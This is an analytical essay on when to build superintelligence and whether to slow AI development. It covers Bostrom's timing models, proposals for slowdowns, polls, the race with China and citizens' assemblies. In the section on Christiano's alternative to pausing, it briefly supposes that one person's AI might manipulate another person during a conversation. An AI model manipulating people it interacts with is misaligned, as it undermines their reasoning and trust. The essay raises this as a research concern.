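Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δp is one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Bostrom likewise says that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Any delay people could realistically cause is tiny by comparison, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety and hardly at all about speed.

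By this reasoning, a decade of public debate is worth the delay if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. The conclusion depends on giving possible future people the same weight as living ones, which many people would not do. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe something only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before technology can save them.

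### The surgery argument

More than twenty years later, Bostrom worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

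(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years.

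Rearranging the formula shows how much risk remains at that point:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6%, so Bostrom's patient goes ahead with almost a one-in-five chance that the operation kills everyone. Another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the people who would die in that year. If the risk fell by half each year, it would be worth waiting until it reached 3.4%. If it fell by only 1% a year, the patient would go ahead under the formula at a risk of 69%, because waiting would achieve little.

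Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The waiting times below come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| What the model includes | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Also counts each later year for 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
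| Also makes life after success twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Also makes people averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

He concludes that these changes don't overturn the basic result that long waits make sense only in special cases. That seems right for the middle column. In the last column, changing only the assumptions about people's preferences moves the answer from no wait to 29 years and back. Many who fear superintelligence think safety research is progressing slowly, so that column matters most to them.

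The death rate also needs correcting. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that lower rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answer for this example is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

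In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they could deploy, because they can study it directly. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later warnings, or become a permanent ban.

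In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. The label "accelerationist" fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to the paper's readers, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

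Even on that view, no single date suits everybody. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. These differences are a reason not to leave the date to a few company heads, whose interests may not match other people's. People have to decide how much weight to give everyone's interests before a formula can show what follows.

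### Whether the benefits would arrive

These calculations all assume that a successful superintelligence would deliver the promised cures. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, disputes this. It argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a system far ahead of people on some of them may be poor at what a particular problem requires. Even a system with the greatest possible intelligence on every dimension might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. The chapter says that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve our largest problems, and concludes that our reasons to expect such solutions soon are too weak to justify substantial risks.

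Some of the chapter's evidence is several years old and concerns the weaknesses of much earlier models. Its complaint about missing explanations is less dated. A system might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients and factories would have to make it.

In Bostrom's first model, the acceptable risk stays high even when the benefits are doubtful. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years, and people otherwise live 40 years. Life expectancy after success is then 0.1 × 1400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. At a 1% chance it is still 25%. The possible gain is so large that it dominates the result, much as the infinite reward does in Pascal's wager, which is a reason to distrust the model when its inputs are guesses.

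A better reply is that people may not need superintelligence to get many of the benefits. Narrower AI systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could speed up medicine without the same danger of losing control. Bostrom concedes that this would change his conclusion. If people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, a launch in 50 years might make sense, because so many more of them would live to see it. In his simple formula, cutting the death rate before launch by 90% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 32 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 1.7%. The effect is smaller in his detailed model, unless people care a lot about the distant future.

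Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although a lot depends on it. He thinks near-superintelligent systems would be slow to reduce deaths because clinical trials take time. But trials would also slow any cures from superintelligence. If medicine has to wait for trials in either case, the years saved by an early launch are worth less than he assumes in his model.

### Haste and backlash

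John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that going faster might even delay AI's benefits. He warns that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could set off a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. Just Security (2025) compares AI to nuclear power, which lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

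The argument depends on how likely and how long such a backlash would be. Suppose that skipping safety tests brings a technology forward by g years but adds a probability q of a disaster after which the public blocks the technology for B years. Haste then causes more delay than it saves if

q · B > g

If skipping the tests saves one year and a backlash would last 20, skipping them causes more delay on average if it raises the risk of a backlash by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, and nuclear power is a rough guide to them. A nuclear plant stands in one place for decades and needs a licence, while a company can copy an AI model to another country in minutes. A backlash in one country might therefore move AI development elsewhere without stopping it.

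Opposition can also grow without a disaster. *Should we live in fear of AI* (Tax Research UK, 2026) quotes a Financial Times column by Camilla Cavendish, who thinks voters "won't wait forever for someone to slow things down" and may turn to sabotage. According to Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?*, only 35% of Virginia's voters would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The newsletter also cites Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar with the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks AI regulation is inevitable and delay will only produce worse rules, though the newsletter's author sees a case for keeping calm.

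Leicht's argument can appeal even to people who want AI to develop quickly. They may accept a moderate rule now because a frightened parliament might pass a harsher one later. But legislators can also make bad rules by rushing before any disaster. New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligence could lead them to pass ill-conceived laws that outlast the fear.

### Option value

In their 1974 paper on developing natural areas, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting can be valuable even to people who don't mind risk. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but once the valley is flooded, nobody can restore it, whatever people later learn about its value. Building therefore gives up the chance to decide with better information, and Arrow and Fisher argued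 that the government should weigh this loss against the benefits of building. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

Let B be the benefit of building compared with leaving the valley alone, and suppose everyone will know B next year. The option value is then

V = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. Say that B is equally likely to be +30 or −20. Building now is worth 5 on average. A government that waits will build only in the good case, which is worth 15 on average, so V is 10. If a year without the dam costs 4, waiting is still better by 6. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for nothing, it would lose no option by building at once, and there would be no reason to wait.

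Publishing an AI model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it) is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Creating a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would be a far more serious irreversible step. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Companies can build next year what they did not build this year, but that does not help people who die in the meantime, and a slowdown in one country may give its rivals a permanent lead. The value of keeping options open favours waiting only if building closes off more options than waiting does, and if people learn something useful while they wait.

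Bostrom's model of safety testing shows what useful learning could look like. The developers start out not knowing whether their system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They test the system as they make it safer, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best plan, the launch date depends on the test results. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. The tests are worth much less if the developers are unwilling to act on the results.

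### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, applies the same reasoning to a rule. A parliament must decide how to regulate frontier AI, and a wrong rule would cause society a loss of 100 units. If the parliament decides today, it has a 30% chance of getting the rule wrong, so the expected loss is 30 units. Three months of deliberation would cut this chance to 20% but cause a loss of 6 units, partly through harm that a rule would have prevented.

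If nothing else happened, waiting would cost 26 and the parliament should wait. But each month there is some chance that events decide first, for the reasons that people who think time is short give. A disaster might force an emergency law, for instance, or companies might release a system that no rule can recall. Suppose this would cost 60. The expected cost of waiting is

W = c + S · e · L + (1 − S) · X, with S = (1 − h)ⁿ

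where c is the cost of deliberating, e the chance of error afterwards, L the cost of a wrong rule, X the loss if events decide first, h the monthly chance that they do, and n the number of months. S is the chance that the deliberation finishes in time. With h at 2%, S is 0.941 and

W = 6 + 0.941 × 20 + 0.059 × 60 ≈ 28.4

which is slightly better than deciding now. With h at 5%, S falls to 0.857 and W rises to about 31.7, so deciding now is better. The two choices are equally good at about 3.5% a month.

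Reversibility matters more than these small differences suggest. A bad rule might cause a loss of 40 instead of 100 if the parliament can quickly notice and repeal it, or 200 if companies have spent years adapting to it. The loss from deciding too late could also be much larger than 60 if nobody can undo it.

| Assumptions | Cost of deciding now | Cost of waiting three months | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
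| Original example, h = 2% | 30 | 28.4 | Wait |
| Original example, h = 5% | 30 | 31.7 | Decide now |
| Rule easy to repeal (L = 40), h = 2% | 12 | 17.1 | Decide now |
| Rule hard to repeal (L = 200), h = 5% | 60 | 48.9 | Wait |
| Events cannot be undone (X = 600), h = 2% | 30 | 60.1 | Decide now |

The harder a rule is to repeal, the more deliberation it needs. When events would do irreversible damage, even a 0.25% chance of them each month is enough to make deciding now better than waiting. New Humanist points out that the EU AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry dates that would force lawmakers to reconsider it. They can still amend it when they want to, as the Digital Omnibus shows.

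The parliament could also pass a provisional rule today and replace it after three months of deliberation. If the provisional rule has the same 30% chance of being wrong, but the loss from a mistake is only 10 because the rule lasts three months, the expected loss from that rule is 3. Adding 6 for deliberating and 20 for the remaining chance of error gives a total of 29. This is lower than the total for deciding once and for all, and also lower than the total for waiting if h is above about 2.6% a month. The approach works only if the provisional rule prevents events from settling the question first and the parliament returns to it as promised.

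The example also assumes that a rule starts protecting people on the day the parliament adopts it. Under the EU AI Act, the duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year after the Act entered into force. During such a gap, events can settle the matter before the rule applies, whether the parliament decides now or waits. The only advantage of deciding now is then the extra time the rule is in effect.

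Some of the inputs can be measured. A government can estimate the cost of three months of hearings and look at how long past legislatures took to repeal mistaken laws. The monthly chance h is much harder to estimate, because forecasts of when decisive systems will arrive differ by more than twenty years. The loss X is harder still if it includes extinction, since its size depends on whether future generations count. Even the 30% chance of error is uncertain, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about which rule would be wrong.

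The drop in the chance of error from 30% to 20% matters most to anyone asking for a slower debate. With h at 2%, deliberation has to bring that chance below about 21.7% for waiting to be better than deciding now. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, eight weeks of well-organised argument hardly changed the forecasters' estimates. If three months of deliberation improved a parliament's chance of error as little, say from 30% to 28%, waiting would be worse than deciding now even with no chance of events deciding first. But forecasters who keep their estimates might still agree on a better rule. Researchers could test that by asking people to design a rule before and after deliberating and having independent experts check both versions for loopholes and unintended effects.

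## Slowing AI development so that debate can catch up

In the worked example, the parliament did better to decide at once when events had a 5% chance each month of settling the question first. If slower development cut that chance to 2.5%, the expected loss from waiting would be 28.9, compared with 30 for deciding at once, so the parliament would do better to deliberate. A slowdown would give people a chance to improve their judgement, though it wouldn't improve it by itself.

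Campaigners, politicians and staff of AI companies have made at least six proposals to slow AI development since 2023. They disagree about what to slow, who should end the slowdown, and whether the extra time is for the public or for safety researchers.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the first proposal in March 2023. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to agree on safety protocols.

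Few of the people who signed the letter seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed with much hope that companies would stop, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. One thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that a count of signatures is a poor measure of support for a particular policy.

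The institute's next proposal, a one-sentence statement in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Of the six proposals, this one comes closest to giving the public a veto. More than 50,000 people endorsed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would impose a moratorium on AI data centres across the United States and ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the gains, and that data centres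 did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. People could argue for decades over whether workers had received a fair share, so in practice the moratorium would end when Congress chose to end it. It would slow AI only indirectly, because researchers can improve their methods without new data centres.

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a much longer plan in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move towards superintelligence gradually and publish everything except their models' weights. Kokotajlo supports the delay because it would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems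 it brings.

Readers of the plan found a conflict between slowing AI development and sharing research openly. One wanted to forbid researchers from sharing their discoveries, since most progress in AI has come from people sharing ideas freely. One co-author replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. Secrecy is therefore a serious drawback if the delay is supposed to help debate, though less of one if the slowdown is meant only for safety work.

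Three weeks later, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and reports that signatories on the first evening included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Scripps News later summarised the letter as a request to slow the pace of AI, which is more than it asked for. thezvi thinks so many people signed because the letter requested only the tools for a slowdown. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" played down the danger.

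The US government had already slowed some releases without any such tools. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. But a developer can still use a model internally while its release is delayed, including to build the next one.

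In September, Amodei (2026) proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He would first place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but more slowly. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they could learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that slowing down would give society time for public deliberation, though most of his argument is about safety research.

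Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that a company in first place has less to fear from a slowdown than its competitors do, so it should not decide how fast development goes.

| Proposal | What it would slow | How long | Who decides when it ends | What the time is for |
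|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or governments if developers refuse | Safety protocols |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Proving safety and winning consent |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | AI data centres and some hardware exports | Until safeguards exist | In effect, Congress | Legislation on safety, jobs and energy |
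| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Progress towards superintelligence | About ten years | Mainly the United States and China | Alignment and social preparation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Open | Open | Building tools for a later slowdown |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Growth in frontier capabilities | Perhaps a year or two | Companies at first, then governments | Mostly alignment, with some public deliberation |

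None of the three open letters says who would organise a public debate or what question it should answer. The superintelligence statement makes public support a condition without explaining how anyone would know it had been met.

### What would count as public buy-in

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | What it asked | Who answered | Result |
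|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 2,140 adults | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Whether US companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 1,202 adults | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
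| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 2,051 adults | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Whether Americans' "use of artificial intelligence" is speeding ahead, lagging or going at a suitable speed | 1,005 registered voters | 59% too quickly |

Most Americans evidently feel that AI is moving too fast, and the feeling is common in both parties. Majorities of Republicans agreed in three of the four polls with published party figures. In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats.

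The size of the majority is much less certain. Quinnipiac and CBS asked, about a week apart, what companies should do, and their totals differ by 22 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points (√(3.5² + 2.5²)), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. News during the week may have had some effect, but the more likely cause is Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end.

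These polls also mostly measure support for slowing AI development, whereas the buy-in the statement calls for is consent to build superintelligence. The closest measure of that consent is the share of people who would keep the current pace or go faster, which was 44% in the CBS poll and 19% in the Quinnipiac poll. It is a poor substitute because none of the questions mentioned superintelligence, the diseases AI might cure, or China.

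A stricter test would ask about one proposal in several fair wordings and count only the lowest result. If s₁ to sₙ are the shares in favour under n wordings and θ is the required share, the public supports the proposal when

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ θ

Applied loosely to the five polls, this test gives 55% support for the view that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. That is enough for a simple majority, but not for a threshold of 60% or a requirement that a majority of each party agree. The test doesn't specify the threshold θ or which public to count, although a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nigeria as much as people in Ohio.

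People might change their answers to a poll if they knew more: someone who wants a ban might learn that it would delay a cancer drug, and someone who wants fast development might read about the break-in at Hugging Face. Pollsters could repeat their questions after people had heard the arguments on both sides, and count only the remaining support as buy-in. A randomly chosen group of people could do this in more depth, as later proposals for giving the public a say over the pace of development suggest.

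### Christiano's alternative to pausing

Before he called for slower development in 2026, Paul Christiano described another way to protect public reasoning from a race. He observes that competition and deliberation change people in different ways. Competition favours those who hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and adopt whichever ideas spread best, while deliberation lets people work out what they want and rely on an AI only once they trust its judgement. If both happen at once, a society may end up with the values that helped it win, even if it would not have chosen them.

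In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob disagree about the future and are also rivals for money and power. They could agree to stop competing until they have talked things through. Christiano considers this a lot to ask, because they would have to give up any economic activity that might help one of them later. The alternative is to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob each have an AI system that earns money for them and keeps them safe. The AIs go on competing while the humans deliberate at their own speed. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained.

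The slowdown proposals are partial versions of the first option. Even if companies trained new models at half the present rate, they would still compete for customers and lobby governments, so the debate would stay under commercial pressure. Decoupling avoids that pressure, but it requires AI systems that faithfully serve the people they act for, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The two options may therefore work best in sequence, with a slowdown first to give researchers time to build AI that people can trust to compete for them.

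Christiano is less sure what to do about persuasion. Alice has to listen to Bob to learn from him, but Bob's AI might use the conversation to manipulate her. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised another objection. He suspected that competition had kept deliberation sound, because societies that reasoned badly lost ground to others. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift like fashions in clothing. He thought bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Neither had data for these numbers, but Dai's worry applies on a smaller scale to any slowdown, because people who have more time may just become more confident in what they already believe.

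### Whether people use the time

Biologists have tried at least twice to delay research to allow time for debate. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied, although no law required it.

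In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The scientists had used their time well to address technical safety, but the organisers had kept wider ethical questions and biological weapons off the agenda, and the public had hardly any part in the decision.

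Public deliberation came afterwards, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to this work, and later extended the halt. The city set up a review board of residents from outside the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council made those precautions law the next month, about seven months after it first asked for a halt.

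The second attempt was more ambitious but achieved less. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The following March, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed in *Nature* a worldwide moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that can be inherited. They suggested that the moratorium last about five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it had given public notice, examined the case openly and found "broad societal consensus" at home.

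The proposed five years ended in March 2024 without governments adopting a worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing, though many already banned it. National academies and the World Health Organization had produced expert reports, and an international summit had repeated in 2023 that the procedure was still unacceptable. A few groups had run small citizens' juries, but no government had established the kind of national consensus the scientists described. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a moratorium of ten more years.

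Cambridge probably succeeded because a particular body had to answer a specific question before a particular laboratory could begin. The appeal in *Nature* gave nobody that job, and neither does the superintelligence statement, which relies on a consensus that nobody has defined. Slowing AI development is also harder than pausing recombinant DNA experiments was in 1974, when the experiments were easy to identify and few companies had money at stake. As the recombinant DNA work went on, experience suggested that the risk was lower than biologists had feared. Safe use of today's AI models would be less reassuring, because the worry is about far more capable systems.

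### Rivals who might not slow down

President Trump objects that the United States would lose its lead. Hendrix reports that Trump told journalists in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei accepts part of this objection. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

That limit is easy to state. Suppose the United States delays some level of capability by D months while China continues at its own pace, L months behind. America still gets there first if

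D < L

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, which would lose that lead if it took even one of Amodei's extra years. But Chinese labs owe part of their progress to American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, which would leave room for one extra year but not two. The longest delay that would preserve the American lead is somewhere between these two estimates, because slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to copy but would not take away what they already know.

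Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that the real American advantage is nine times as much computing power, and that this will matter more as AI systems take over research, because more chips will then mean more researchers. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, based on a tenfold advantage in computing power that it equated with a lead of one to two years. But it was defending AI safety measures in general, and a deliberate delay of a year would use up much more of that lead than a set of safety tests would.

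American AI companies face the same problem with each other that the United States faces with China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. The US government can solve this problem by requiring all American companies to slow down at once, but it cannot impose that requirement on China.

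David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, objected to the companies' motives. In October 2025, well before Amodei's essay, he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators and hold back smaller competitors. Trump later raised the opposite objection, that regulation would hurt the companies seeking it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

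The suspicion of capture is reasonable and justifies examining the rules. A rule that only rich companies could satisfy would help Anthropic against start-ups, but the rule Amodei now proposes applies only to frontier developers, so it would mainly restrain Anthropic and its largest competitors. It could still protect their position if it stopped anyone else from catching up, so Karpf's question about who sets the pace is the better form of the objection.

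Beijing sees Amodei's proposal to slow AI development as a plan to hold China back. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, which means that China would have to stay behind if it agreed to slow down.

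The New Indian Express presses this point with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on how each country weighs victory against disaster, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but distrust each other (a stag hunt, in game theory), or the leader may pause while the other sprints to catch up. In the last case, the country behind stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chips are cut off. If the model is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls would, though the controls might still protect the lead if the countries reached no agreement.

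Each side would also have to check on the other. The newspaper observes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites could count missiles for the later arms treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An agreement that limits chips and admits inspectors is therefore more realistic than one that limits the rate of self-improvement. Even an agreement on chips could fail. A reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* pointed out that if both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly on hardware that inspectors had missed.

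### The proposals in December 2026

The pause that the 2023 letter asked for never happened. The data-centre bill does not appear to have reached a vote in Congress, although more than 100 local communities had passed their own moratoriums by the time Sanders announced it. The American and Chinese governments had not agreed to the slowdown in *AI 2040*. The superintelligence statement moved closer to legislation when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes that ban as permanent, whereas the statement would allow a ban to be lifted once scientists and the public agree.

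OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the president rejected a slowdown. Amodei's first step, admitting evaluators, had advanced furthest. OpenAI had also promised to admit them, and METR's researchers had already spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining an extra year for debate would take four to six generations of models. The real gain would be smaller because companies could keep working with their older models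 during each wait.

Anthropic has begun a milder slowdown on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company waits 14 days after training each new model and will delay training its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic intends to spend those six weeks on security and alignment. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

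He would let a qualified agency decide which capabilities require which safeguards, and has not proposed any values himself. Engineers can measure what a model can do, and while they work, the public could deliberate on how much danger to accept in return for its benefits.

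## How citizens' assemblies work and what they have said about AI

Citizens' assemblies are the best-known way for a small group to deliberate on behalf of the public. Their members spend days learning and talking before making joint recommendations. The OECD counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies. Their subjects range from town planning to abortion, but only a few have dealt with AI.

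### From the question to the official response

The body that commissions an assembly usually sets the question it starts with. Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned one in 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The ministry asked 60 people how they thought AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. A narrower question, such as whether an auditor must approve a new model before its release, would have produced a more usable answer but left members less room to object that the ministry was asking about the wrong thing.

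Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, and the members then hear evidence. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, describes one assembly's first weekend, which included demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health and defence. Specialists then answered the members' written questions. Academics, business people and officials spoke at later sessions, and a final group of experts criticised the members' draft.

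Most of the discussion takes place in small groups with a facilitator, who keeps the talk on topic and stops a few people from dominating it. At an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the members first agreed on their own rules, including equal speaking time and confidentiality within the groups. The AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly day by day.

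The Swiss members had sorted their concerns into eight clusters by the end of the second day. On the third day they argued over which mattered most and settled on five. They wrote proposals on the fourth day, voted where they had to choose between them, and watched an editor correct the wording on a large screen. The Belgian members voted on each message separately, and the report records why some abstained or objected. One man opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage because it was hard to say whether the polluter was the developer or the user.

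The last step is a response from the people in power. Belgian ministers, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups responded at a ceremony five weeks after the final vote.

| Step | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations and lottery | 20 days | Several weeks, including a survey |
| Evidence | Most of the first weekend, then shorter sessions | About a day and a half |
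| Discussion and choice of issues | Most of the second weekend | About a day and a half |
| Drafting | One day | About a day, over days three and four |
| Voting on the final text | Half a day | Part of day four |
| Presentation or report | Five weeks later | About three months later |

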